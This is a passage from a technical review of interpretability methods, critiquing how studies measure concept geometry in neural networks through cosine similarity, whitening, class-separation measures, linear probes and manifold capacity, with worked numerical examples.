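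*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much of the decoding evidence could come from words alone. Sofroniew and colleagues had instructed the story writer never to use the emotion word or its synonyms. Their example for "desperate", about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, avoids the word but contains many words that often occur near it. The replication used new stories, because the originals are not public, and represented them by averages of static word vectors, which are the same in every context. These averages were enough to identify the emotion, even on new topics. The static vectors of the emotion words alone recovered most of the effect, and directions built from stories improved AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.13. The replication doesn't affect the steering results, but it does mean that decoding an emotion from such stories is weak evidence that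 a model represents more than word associations.

The same concern applies to the 1,036 vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues found that counts of words and word pairs separate the two sides of a pair with a median AUROC of 0.986. To test whether the vectors depend on a few words, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the vectors. Eight of the ten had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, while the cosine for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. So most of these ten vectors depend little on the replaced words, though they could still depend on the rest of the vocabulary. A stricter control would build all 1,036 vectors from static word vectors and check how much of the cosine table they reproduce.

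### Structure in SAE dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders find directions without using stories or labels, so their dictionaries avoid the problem of concepts that share a story. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B at three scales.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms. If one direction turns male words into female ones, then "woman" minus "man" should equal "queen" minus "king". They computed the differences between pairs of vectors and grouped similar differences. Among SAE directions this produced mostly noise, so they turned to the model's own activations for related words, such as countries and their capitals. At layer 0 the differences varied mainly with word length, which hid the relation that Austria and Vienna share with Switzerland and Bern. Removing such distractors with linear discriminant analysis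 (LDA), which keeps the directions along which groups differ most relative to their internal spread, made the parallelograms much clearer.

LDA uses the group labels, and when there are more dimensions than examples, it can find a projection that makes even arbitrary groups look tight. Fitting it to shuffled labels, or testing it on word pairs held out from the fitting, would show how much of the improvement comes from overfitting.

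At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether SAE latents that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They recorded which of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 were active in each 256-token block of 50,000 documents. They then grouped the latents twice, by how often they occurred together and by cosine similarity. The best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. One of the groups was active mainly on code and mathematics.

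The two groupings agreed better than they did after random shuffling, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier also predicted a latent's co-occurrence group better from its direction than from a random direction, by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship is many standard deviations from zero.

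At the largest scale, Li and colleagues examined the covariance matrix of the directions. Its eigenvalues fall off as a power law, whereas evenly spread directions would give roughly equal eigenvalues. The slope is −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, so the directions are most unevenly spread in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues also report that the directions cluster most strongly there, but they describe the "clustering entropy" of the middle layers as reduced, which would mean weaker clustering by their own definition.

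The Apollo Research post argues that superposition alone can't explain how SAE directions are arranged. The co-occurrence groups suggest that co-occurrence explains part of the arrangement in a language model, as it did in the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues. The post also considers a more radical possibility, that the network arranges texts by meaning and the SAE merely finds clusters in that arrangement. The latents would then be a by-product, and a theory of how networks pack them would not explain the arrangement itself.

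### Choosing an origin

Cosine similarity compares vectors as seen from the origin, so it changes when the origin moves. Suppose that each concept vector is vᵢ = s + eᵢ. The component s is common to all of them and has squared length 9. The parts eᵢ have length one and are at right angles to each other and to s. For any two concepts,

vᵢ · vⱼ = 9 and ‖vᵢ‖² = 9 + 1 = 10, so cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = 0.9.

After subtracting s, every cosine is 0. Both measurements are correct, even though the concepts are nearly parallel before the subtraction and orthogonal after it.

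Since s is unknown in practice, researchers subtract the mean of the n vectors instead. The mean contains a small part of every eᵢ, so the cosines after centring are −1/(n − 1) rather than 0. That is −0.001 for 1,036 vectors, but −0.5 for three and −1 for two. Centring a very small set therefore makes its members look opposed regardless of what they represent.

A difference of means avoids one version of this problem, because a constant added to all activations cancels out. The difference vectors can still share a component, as the 1,036 vectors do with their good-to-bad mode. Removing that mode would raise the participation ratio only from 10.3 to about 14, so most of the structure is in other modes.

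The origin also matters for the emotion vectors, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured each emotion relative to the mean of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues object that if most of the other emotions are negative, the vector for "calm" mainly points from negative to positive, and that its meaning changes whenever the list of emotions changes. Their paired design removes the dependence on the list, but the vector then depends on which opposite they choose.

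### Whitening and the causal inner product

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token y from the dot product of two vectors. One, λ(x), represents the context x, and the other, γ(y), is the token's own "unembedding" vector:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the angles between token vectors unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. The training objective therefore doesn't determine those angles.

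*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising, given this freedom, that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. It proposes an explanation based on the observation that a concept's context and token vectors often point in similar directions. Changing one concept should usually not affect the odds of an unrelated one, so the context vector of the first and the token vector of the second have a small dot product. If each concept's context and token vectors are also aligned, the two token vectors must be nearly orthogonal.

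Park, Choe and Veitch use the freedom to choose an inner product to make independent concepts orthogonal. Their causal inner product, uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v, is equivalent to whitening the token vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Whitening subtracts the mean token vector and rescales the space so that the token vectors have the same variance in every direction. For example, if the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. But two vectors that start out as (1, 1) and (1, −1) go from a cosine of 0 to −0.8. Whitening reduces the overlap that comes from directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot, but it doesn't make every pair orthogonal.

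### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They give each concept w a vector ℓ_w in the whitened space. For a concept inside a broader one, they derive that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

Going from "animal" to the more specific "mammal" thus changes nothing along the animal direction. They also derive that the members of a category form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions) and that hierarchies form polytopes built from simplices. To check this, they estimated vectors in Google's Gemma model for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

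Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the original code on three kinds of data that should not have shown this geometry: emotion words, five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and the animal categories with random vectors in place of the trained token vectors. They found right angles in all three, and simplices for the nonsense categories and the random vectors. They also note that the framework covers only concepts that can be expressed by changing one token, such as "king" to "queen", and that it's unclear how to apply it to sycophancy or truthfulness.

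Their explanation is that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. They illustrate it with a vocabulary of six letters whose whitened vectors have length one and are exactly orthogonal. Let a, b and c be "bleggs", a made-up category, with ℓ_blegg = (ℓ_a + ℓ_b + ℓ_c)/3. Then ℓ_blegg · ℓ_a is 1/3, and so is ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg, which gives

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_a − ℓ_blegg) = 0.

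This is the animal–mammal relation for a meaningless category. Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which the relation fails. It holds for the average, which is what Park and colleagues' definition gives. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal, but random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.02.

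Part of the result also follows from the definition. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ_w to the average projection of the concept's words onto its direction, so the average difference between those words and ℓ_w is exactly orthogonal to ℓ_w, whatever the words are. Testing the claim therefore requires words left out of the estimate. The simplices are even less informative, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do.

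The emotion test is less convincing than the other two. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions and treated their orthogonality as a sign that something was wrong. But the two vectors may share a component because both concepts are emotions. If joy is (1, 1) and sadness is (1, −1), with the first coordinate standing for emotion in general, their cosine is 0, and they point in opposite directions only after their mean is subtracted. The tests with nonsense categories and untrained vectors don't depend on assumptions about which concepts should be opposites, and they are enough to show that right angles and simplices alone are not evidence of learned structure.

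Park and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but the slides for their 2025 conference talk include a relevant control. They show the cosines between all the WordNet vectors alongside the concepts' distances in the hierarchy and the cosines of shuffled vectors. This lets readers check whether the large cosines belong to related concepts, rather than just whether unrelated concepts have small cosines, which chance would produce anyway.

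Shuffling is still too easy a baseline to beat, because the words for a broad concept include the words for the narrower ones inside it. In the six-letter example, ℓ_a and ℓ_blegg have a cosine of 0.58 because a is one of the three bleggs, and shuffling the estimated vectors would remove that overlap too. A better null baseline would come from keeping the shape of the hierarchy, filling it with random words and estimating every vector again. Only the excess over that baseline would be evidence that the model has learned the hierarchy.

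*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) tests a more specific prediction, derived from how often words appear near one another. The principal components of word vectors should separate the branches of WordNet in order, from coarse divisions to finer ones. For example, they should separate plants from animals before birds from mammals, an order that random vectors would produce only by chance. The predicted order appears in vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns from neighbouring words, and in the representations of large language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real, but it comes from the statistics of text and doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

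## Distances between labelled groups of activations

Researchers measure how well two labelled groups of activations are separated by comparing the gap between the groups with the spread within them. Angles between concept directions don't account for this spread. There are several formulas for the comparison, and they can give opposite answers on the same data.

### Measures of distance and spread

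The simplest measure is the ratio of inter-class to intra-class distance, which is the average distance between examples from different groups divided by the average distance between examples from the same group. A ratio of 1 means that examples from different groups are, on average, as far apart as examples from the same group. For the eight toy reviews introduced earlier, the averages are 5.87 and 3.60, so the ratio is 1.63. Some researchers replace ordinary (Euclidean) distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

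Another measure divides the distance between the two means by the typical distance of an example from its own group's mean:

s = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)).

Here Σ_A and Σ_B are the groups' covariance matrices, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal entries, giving the total variance. For the reviews, s = 5/√5.5 ≈ 2.13. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, use 1/s² to study why features learned on some image classes also work for new ones. For large groups, the distance ratio is close to √(1 + s²/2), so it gives nearly the same information as s.

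Some work ignores the spread within each group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines models that detect suicidal thoughts in online posts, measures separation by the cosine distance between two groups' mean SAE activations. This distance would be the same for two tight clusters as for two clouds that have the same means but overlap almost completely.

Fisher's criterion, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1930s, looks at one direction w at a time:

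J(w) = (w · (μ_A − μ_B))² / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the average of the two covariance matrices. Along the reviews' sentiment direction, the means are 5 apart and the variance is 0.5, so J = 25/0.5 = 50. The largest value of J over all directions is the square of the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)).

The Mahalanobis distance, D, gives more weight to a difference between group means when it lies in a direction where activations vary little within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and are equally common, the best linear classifier is correct with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

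The Mahalanobis distance between the positive and negative reviews is infinite. Three times the first coordinate minus the second equals 11 for every positive review and 2 for every negative one, so the groups differ in that direction but have no scatter along it. As with linear discriminant analysis, this happens however the examples are labelled when there are more dimensions than examples.

The last two measures work with individual examples. The silhouette of an example is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and researchers usually report the average over all examples. The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between examples from different groups by the largest distance within a group. A value above 1 means that every example is closer to all of its own group than to any example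 in the other group.

| Measure | Toy reviews | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-class to intra-class ratio | 1.63 | Which directions the scatter lies in |
| Mean distance over spread | 2.13 | Which directions the scatter lies in |
| Fisher's criterion (sentiment direction) | 50 | Every direction except the chosen one |
| Mahalanobis distance | infinite | Differences in shape between the groups |
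| Silhouette | 0.39 | Which directions the scatter lies in |
| Dunn index | 0.57 | Every example outside the two extreme pairs |

### Conceptual separation in image classifiers

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) used several of these measures to test whether networks more clearly separate concepts that people find more distinct. They began with ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two networks that sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. For 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars, they recorded the activations just before the final layer, which have 2,048 entries in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2.

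Images of one class were closer to each other than to images of other classes, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. This held for Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance. Ponde and colleagues don't give a formula for Mahalanobis distance. The formula matters because 100 images per class are too few to invert a covariance matrix of that size without some approximation.

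They also built a "blueprint" for each class by averaging the activations of 100 images and scaling the result to add up to one. To compare an image with a blueprint Q, they scaled its activations in the same way to get P and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)),

which is zero when both have the same proportions and ignores how strong the activations are overall. Images matched their own class's blueprint best, and cats and dogs again had the most similar patterns.

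The next test used two kinds of image that are not ImageNet categories, microscopy images and rangoli (a South Asian art form made of geometric and floral patterns). These images differed much more from their own blueprints than images of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The networks' predictions were also more scattered. The most common predicted label covered only 12–22% of the unfamiliar images and the top five covered 37–63%, compared with 89–99% for the familiar classes.

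Comparisons with the blueprints also showed some differences within a class. Turkish road scenes were further from a blueprint of Indian roads than other Indian scenes were, but sleeping and standing cats matched a sleeping-cat blueprint equally well. The Turkish and Indian scenes came from different datasets, so cameras and image processing may account for part of the difference between them.

### Three pairs of text classes

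For language, Ponde and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with BERT-large, a much older and smaller model that reads text in both directions. They chose three pairs of classes that should be increasingly hard to tell apart: computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus the theory of computation, and hateful versus non-hateful tweets. They used 100 texts per class and represented each text by the mean of the final layer's activations over its tokens.

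| Pair | Cosine ratio, GPT-OSS | Cosine ratio, BERT | Covariance difference, GPT-OSS | Covariance difference, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science / Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security / theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful / non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the distinction becomes more ambiguous. The evidence for a gradual decline is weak, because BERT's ratio is slightly higher for the two related fields than for computer science and Shakespeare. In both models, the ratio is much lower for the tweets, but the tweet comparison was also better controlled than the others. Both classes of tweet come from the same corpus, while the computer science texts are textbook-style definitions and the Shakespeare texts are famous quotations. Style and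 period, as well as subject matter, could therefore contribute to the ratio of 1.4 for computer science and Shakespeare.

Two groups with the same mean can still differ in shape, so Ponde and colleagues also compared covariance matrices. They reduced the activations to 50 principal components and computed

F = ‖Σ_A − Σ_B‖ / (½(‖Σ_A‖ + ‖Σ_B‖)),

where ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. F is 0 for identical matrices and about 1.41 for matrices of equal size that have no directions in common. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the class labels 1,000 times and recomputed F. For both academic pairs, the real value was far above the shuffled ones (p < 0.001). For the tweets, it was marginal in GPT-OSS (p = 0.025) and not significant in BERT (p = 0.130).

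The academic results don't isolate a difference in shape, because shuffling mixes two groups with different means, which changes the covariance of both shuffled groups. Centring each group on its own mean before shuffling would remove this problem. The problem hardly affects the tweet results, because the means of the tweet groups are close together.

Ponde and colleagues also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class and split the divergence between the classes into a part due to the means and a part due to the covariances. For the tweets, the covariance part was 93–94%, which they take as confirmation that the means contribute almost nothing. But covariance estimates in 50 dimensions are very noisy with only 100 texts. Two samples of that size from the same bell-shaped distribution would have a covariance part of about 96%, so the split is weak evidence about the classes.

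Ponde and colleagues also tested whether telling the model what to look for would separate the groups better. They put an instruction such as "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:" before every text and left its tokens out of the average. For the tweets, F fell slightly, from 0.416 to 0.389 in GPT-OSS (p = 0.058) and from 0.492 to 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). For computer science and Shakespeare in GPT-OSS, F fell from 1.238 to 1.157 and stayed significant.

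They explain the small drop by saying that an identical prompt pulls all the texts towards a common region of activation space. But shifting all the activations equally would leave every covariance matrix unchanged, and shrinking them all by the same factor would leave F unchanged. If the drop is more than noise, the prompt must have compressed some directions more than others. They tried only one prompt per pair.

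### A ratio near 1 can hide a clear distinction

Ponde and colleagues write that the distinction between hateful and non-hateful tweets "collapses", but they also say that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible. A worked example shows how much these two statements can differ.

Take two groups with bell-shaped distributions in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and means 4 apart. Two examples from the same group differ by a random amount with variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 2,000. For examples from different groups, the gap between the means adds 4² = 16. The distance ratio is

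√(2,016 / 2,000) = 1.004.

Along the line between the means, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and a cut halfway is 2 standard deviations from either mean, so the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time. A distance ratio near 1 does not show that a distinction is absent, because the ratio includes scatter from all 1,000 directions and the classifier needs only the one that joins the means.

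The other measures disagree in the same way. The Mahalanobis distance is 4 and Fisher's criterion along the difference of means is 16, but s is only 0.13 and the silhouette is 0.004. With 100 examples per group, the Dunn index is about 0.85, higher than the 0.57 for the toy reviews, even though the reviews don't overlap along the sentiment direction and these two groups do. In 1,000 dimensions all pairwise distances are nearly equal, which keeps the Dunn index close to 1 even for two groups with identical distributions.

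Training can produce this pattern in real networks. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that the scatter within classes shrank steadily in the directions that separate the class means but kept growing in all other directions. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding plain within-class variance when there are many more dimensions than classes, since it penalises a network for variation that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

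Xu and Liu argue that a measure of separation should not change when one stretches or shears the activation space, because the error of the best linear readout doesn't change either. Euclidean and cosine measures fail this requirement. Their own measure, the variability collapse index, meets it:

VCI = 1 − tr(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B).

Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_T is the covariance of all examples together, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. For two groups of equal size, the VCI simplifies to 4/(4 + D²), so it depends only on the Mahalanobis distance D. It is 1 when the means coincide and approaches 0 as the groups separate. The 1,000-dimensional example has a VCI of 0.2.

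### What the tweets' ratio of 1.012 allows

When two vectors are scaled to length one, their cosine distance is half their squared Euclidean distance. The cosine ratio is therefore about 1 + s²/2, with s computed on the scaled vectors. A ratio of 1.012 gives s = 0.155. GPT-OSS's ratio of 1.406 for computer science and Shakespeare gives s = 0.90, so even in the clearest pair the means are less than one typical spread apart.

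The ratio of 1.012 does not determine how well a linear classifier could separate the tweets, because that depends on how the scatter is distributed across dimensions. If the scatter were equal in all 2,880 dimensions of GPT-OSS, the Mahalanobis distance between the means would be 0.155 × √2,880, or 8.3, and classification would be almost perfect. If the same total scatter were spread equally over only 20 dimensions, and the gap between the means lay within them, the distance would be 0.69 and the best accuracy about 64%. Real activations scatter unequally, so the ratio is compatible with almost any accuracy above chance.

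Most of the 0.012 may also be an artefact. Every text has distance zero to itself, and including these zeros lowers the average distance within a class of 100 texts by 1%. Two identical groups would then have a ratio of 1.010. It is unclear from the paper's definition whether the average includes these zeros.

The labels are another reason for caution. The tweets come from a corpus about the 2020 US election, described in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (Grimminger and Klinger, 2021). Its category is "hateful or offensive" and includes name-calling such as "Dementia Joe". One of the texts in Ponde and colleagues' hate class reads "Worship of dictator trump." Two annotators first labelled 100 tweets with a Cohen's kappa of −0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After discussing disagreements and refining the guidelines, they reached 0.42 and then 0.73, and a new annotator reached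 0.62 with one of them. A single annotator then labelled the final set of 3,000 tweets, of which 11.7% were hateful or offensive. Wrong labels pull the two means together. If 20% of each group belonged in the other, the difference of means would shrink to 60% of its true length.

The labels do, however, reflect a learnable difference between the texts. Grimminger and Klinger trained a smaller BERT model further on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 54% of the hateful or offensive tweets and 94% of the others, which would mean 74% accuracy on a balanced set like that of Ponde and colleagues. Further training changes a model's activations, so this result doesn't prove that the original activations separate the classes.

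Ponde and colleagues could have run a useful control on the same corpus. Its tweets are also labelled for stance towards Trump and Biden, with annotator agreement of 0.61 to 0.88. If supportive and opposing tweets also had a cosine ratio near 1, the low ratio for hate speech would reflect how similar short election tweets are in general, and would have little to do with the ambiguity of hate speech. The study used only the final layer, so testing the middle layers would also help.

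### Small-sample bias and label shuffling

The calculations for the two groups in 1,000 dimensions used their true means. A researcher has only estimates, and the errors in these make the means look further apart. If m_A and m_B are the estimated means from n_A and n_B examples, then on average

‖m_A − m_B‖² = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + tr Σ_A / n_A + tr Σ_B / n_B.

With 100 examples per group, each error term is 1,000/100 = 10, so the expected squared distance is 16 + 10 + 10 = 36. The means appear 6 apart when the true distance is 4. Two groups with no difference would have an expected squared distance of 20, and their means would appear about 4.5 apart.

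The correction is to estimate the two error terms from the data and subtract them:

corrected squared distance = ‖m_A − m_B‖² − tr S_A / n_A − tr S_B / n_B,

where S_A and S_B are the sample covariance matrices with n − 1 in the denominator instead of n. The result is right on average, though it can be negative when the true distance is small. Without the correction, the measure 1/s² that Galanti and colleagues use would come out near 28 in this example, while its true value is 62.5. They prove a bound on the gap between the sample and true values, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

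Sampling error inflates Mahalanobis distances more, because the inverse covariance matrix is also an estimate. For two groups of 100 activations with no true difference, reduced to 50 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance will average about 1.35. Taken at face value, that distance implies that a classifier could tell the groups apart with 72% accuracy.

Label shuffling provides a null baseline for all of these measures. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels, keeping the group sizes the same, recomputes the measure, and repeats this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Texts from the same author or document should share a label in each shuffle, or the p-value will be too low.

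In the 1,000-dimensional example, the shuffled squared distances would centre on about 20 with a standard deviation of 0.9. A value of 36 is far outside that range, so the test would easily detect the difference, even though the distance ratio is only 1.004. Ponde and colleagues report shuffling only for the covariance measure. Applying it to the means would show whether the tweets' ratio of 1.012 differs from chance.

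As with the SAE co-occurrence groups, ruling out chance doesn't measure the size of a difference. The corrected distance and a probe's accuracy on new examples indicate size better. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a probe that uses the difference of the estimated means would label about 91% of new examples correctly, less than the ideal 97.7% because of errors in the estimated means.

### The Dunn index on local concept embeddings

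Research on vision networks had already used the Dunn index to compare concepts. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) compute a separate vector for a concept such as "car" in each image, because a single vector for the whole dataset hides variants of the concept and its overlap with other concepts. A layer of a vision network produces a stack of maps, each showing where in the image some pattern is active. For each image, they search for the weighted sum of these maps that best reproduces the outline of the object. The list of weights is the image's local concept embedding.

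A concept is then a cloud of such vectors, one for each image that contains it. The vectors are readout weights, not activations. Each describes what sets an object apart from its particular background, so distances between them depend partly on the backgrounds. The main dataset had 3,212 object outlines from 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals, and the researchers tested six networks.

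They adapted the Dunn index to score one concept against all the others, dividing the smallest distance to any other concept's vectors by the average distance within the concept. Across the six networks, cars, trucks and buses scored between 0.04 and 0.15, cats and dogs between 0.07 and 0.22, and zebras between 0.36 and 0.78.

Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the vehicle clusters and found two causes for the low scores. The truck category is very broad, ranging from vans and pickups to semi-trailers. Some objects had also been labelled twice, once as a car and once as a truck, which produced two nearly identical vectors. A single such object brings the smallest distance between the clusters close to zero, however well the other cars and trucks separate. A low Dunn index is therefore weak evidence that two concepts overlap in general, though it is a good reason to look at the closest pair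 of examples.

The index also tends to fall as the number of examples grows, because more examples give more chances for a close pair. In DETR, an object-detection network, the people category scored 0.39, lower than eight of the ten animal categories. Yet when the researchers looked up each vector's five nearest neighbours, retrieval worked best for people, with a mean average precision of 0.92 compared with 0.71 for animals. This test has the opposite bias, since a category with 500 examples offers more correct neighbours.

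Mikriukov and colleagues also report an overlap ratio, which is less fragile because it uses every example. It is the share of a concept's examples that are closer to an example of the other concept than to any other example of their own, so one double label barely changes it. By this measure, trucks and, to a lesser extent, buses still overlap with cars, so labelling errors do not fully explain the overlap. The number of examples may also contribute, because cars are the largest category after people.

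## Classifiers, capacity and overlap as measures of separation

The cosine ratio of 1.012 for hateful and other tweets is compatible with almost any classification accuracy above chance. Training a linear classifier shows more directly whether it can distinguish two groups, though the result depends on how the researcher trains and tests it.

### Scoring a probe

A linear probe assigns an activation x to one group if the score w · x + b is positive. Its held-out accuracy is the share of examples not used in training that it assigns correctly.

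AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset b doesn't affect it. Suppose a sentiment probe trained on film reviews scores restaurant reviews so high that it classifies them all as positive. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, but its AUROC can still be 1 if every positive review scores above every negative one. In that case the direction separates the two classes and only the cut-off is wrong.

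If a probe makes no errors, its margin is the distance from the cut to the nearest example. In the toy reviews, the lowest reading for a positive review along the difference of means is 5.6 and the highest for a negative review is 2.2, so a cut halfway between them has a margin of 1.7. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest margin, would tilt the direction by about 18 degrees and reach 1.8. Like the Dunn index, the margin depends on a few extreme examples.

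### Why training accuracy means little

Ponde and colleagues had 200 tweets, and each GPT-OSS activation vector has 2,880 entries. If the 200 activation vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can reach perfect training accuracy on any set of +1 and −1 labels, whether they record which tweets are hateful or are assigned at random. The probe's weights are a solution w to the equation Xw = y, where the rows of X are the activation vectors and y lists the labels.

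Thomas Cover worked out the general case in the 1960s. Take P points in N dimensions in general position, which means that every set of up to N of them is linearly independent. As Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, state his result, a hyperplane through the origin can produce

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1,

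of the 2^P possible labellings. If P is at most N, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and equals 2^(P−1), so all 2^P labellings are separable. At P = 2N, exactly half of them are. For large N the share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 close to that ratio, so even 5,000 texts in 2,880 dimensions would be separable under practically any labelling.

A positive margin on the training data is no better as evidence. If 200 activations point in random directions, a hyperplane can separate them however they are labeled, with a margin of about 7% (1/√200) of their length.

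### Held-out data and control labels

A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss is right about half the time on held-out examples. Testing on held-out examples helps only if there are enough of them. With 40 held-out tweets, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so a result of 60% is weak evidence that the probe does better than chance. Texts by the same author should also be kept together, either in the training set or in the test set.

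A probe can be accurate on held-out data and still give a misleading result. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which linear probes reached high accuracy on random control tasks. In the best-known design, by Hewitt and Liang, each word gets a random category that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Words in the test set also occur in the training set, so a probe can do well by recognising individual words. If it does almost as well on the random categories as on real ones, such as noun and verb, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar. Shuffling the labels token by token would not reveal this problem, because the same word would then get different labels.

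### Manifold capacity

A probe tests one labelling, whereas manifold capacity, which comes from statistical physics, measures how many clouds of activations a linear classifier can separate under random labellings. Researchers call each cloud a manifold, even when it is a finite set of points.

Each of P concepts forms a cloud of points in N dimensions, and each cloud is labelled +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. A labelling is separable if some hyperplane through the origin has all the +1 clouds on one side and all the −1 clouds on the other. When P is small compared with N, almost every labelling is separable, and when P is large, almost none is. The capacity α is the ratio P/N at which this changes. It gives the number of clouds that can be separated per dimension, so it reflects both packing density and separability. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes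 it as a measure of "packability".

A real layer has a fixed number of dimensions, so researchers project the clouds onto smaller random subspaces and look for the dimension n at which half of the random labellings are separable. The capacity is then P/n.

Some extreme cases are easy to work out:

- If each cloud is a single point, Cover's result gives α = 2, the maximum in this theory.
- If each cloud consists of M unrelated points, there are M × P points in all, and they are separable up to M × P = 2N. That gives α = 2/M.
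- If each cloud extends without limit in D directions, the weight vector w has to be at right angles to all of them. The P clouds use up P × D dimensions, and the remaining N − PD have to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives α = 2/(1 + 2D).

For clouds in between, Chung and colleagues use anchor points. For each labelling of the clouds, at most one point per cloud, its anchor point, is enough to fix the separating hyperplane with the widest margin. A cloud's anchor point moves when the labels of the other clouds change. The cloud's radius R is the typical distance from its centre to its anchor points, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. Its dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread.

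The point of a cloud nearest to the hyperplane lies about R√D closer to it than the centre does, in units where a random centre is typically 1 away. Separating the clouds is therefore about as hard as separating their centres with a margin of that size. When R√D is large, the result is

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

Small, low-dimensional clouds thus have a high capacity. But the radius depends on the distance to the origin, so adding the same vector to every activation changes both the capacity and the cosine similarity.

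SynthSAEBench has 21 concepts per dimension in superposition. This is compatible with a maximum manifold capacity of two per dimension because the two figures assume different labellings. Manifold capacity requires that a hyperplane can split the concepts into two random halves, whereas reading one concept only requires separating it from the rest. If only a small fraction f of the points has the label +1, the capacity for single points grows roughly as 1/(f ln(1/f)). For one point in a thousand, that is about 145 points per dimension. According to Chung and colleagues, clouds gain capacity from such sparse labels only if fR² is much smaller than 1.

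Correlations between clouds also affect capacity. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) shows that for spherical clouds, correlated centres lower capacity in the same way as moving the clouds closer together. It also shows that correlated axes, meaning that the clouds vary in the same directions, raise capacity in the same way as shrinking the radii. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) instead describes high axis alignment as lowering capacity.

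The case of unlimited clouds supports the 2022 result. If all the clouds extend in the same D directions, w must be orthogonal to only D dimensions in total instead of P × D, and for large N the capacity returns to nearly 2. Other shapes may behave differently, so a change in axis alignment alone can't predict whether capacity rises or falls.

### Capacity in image and language networks

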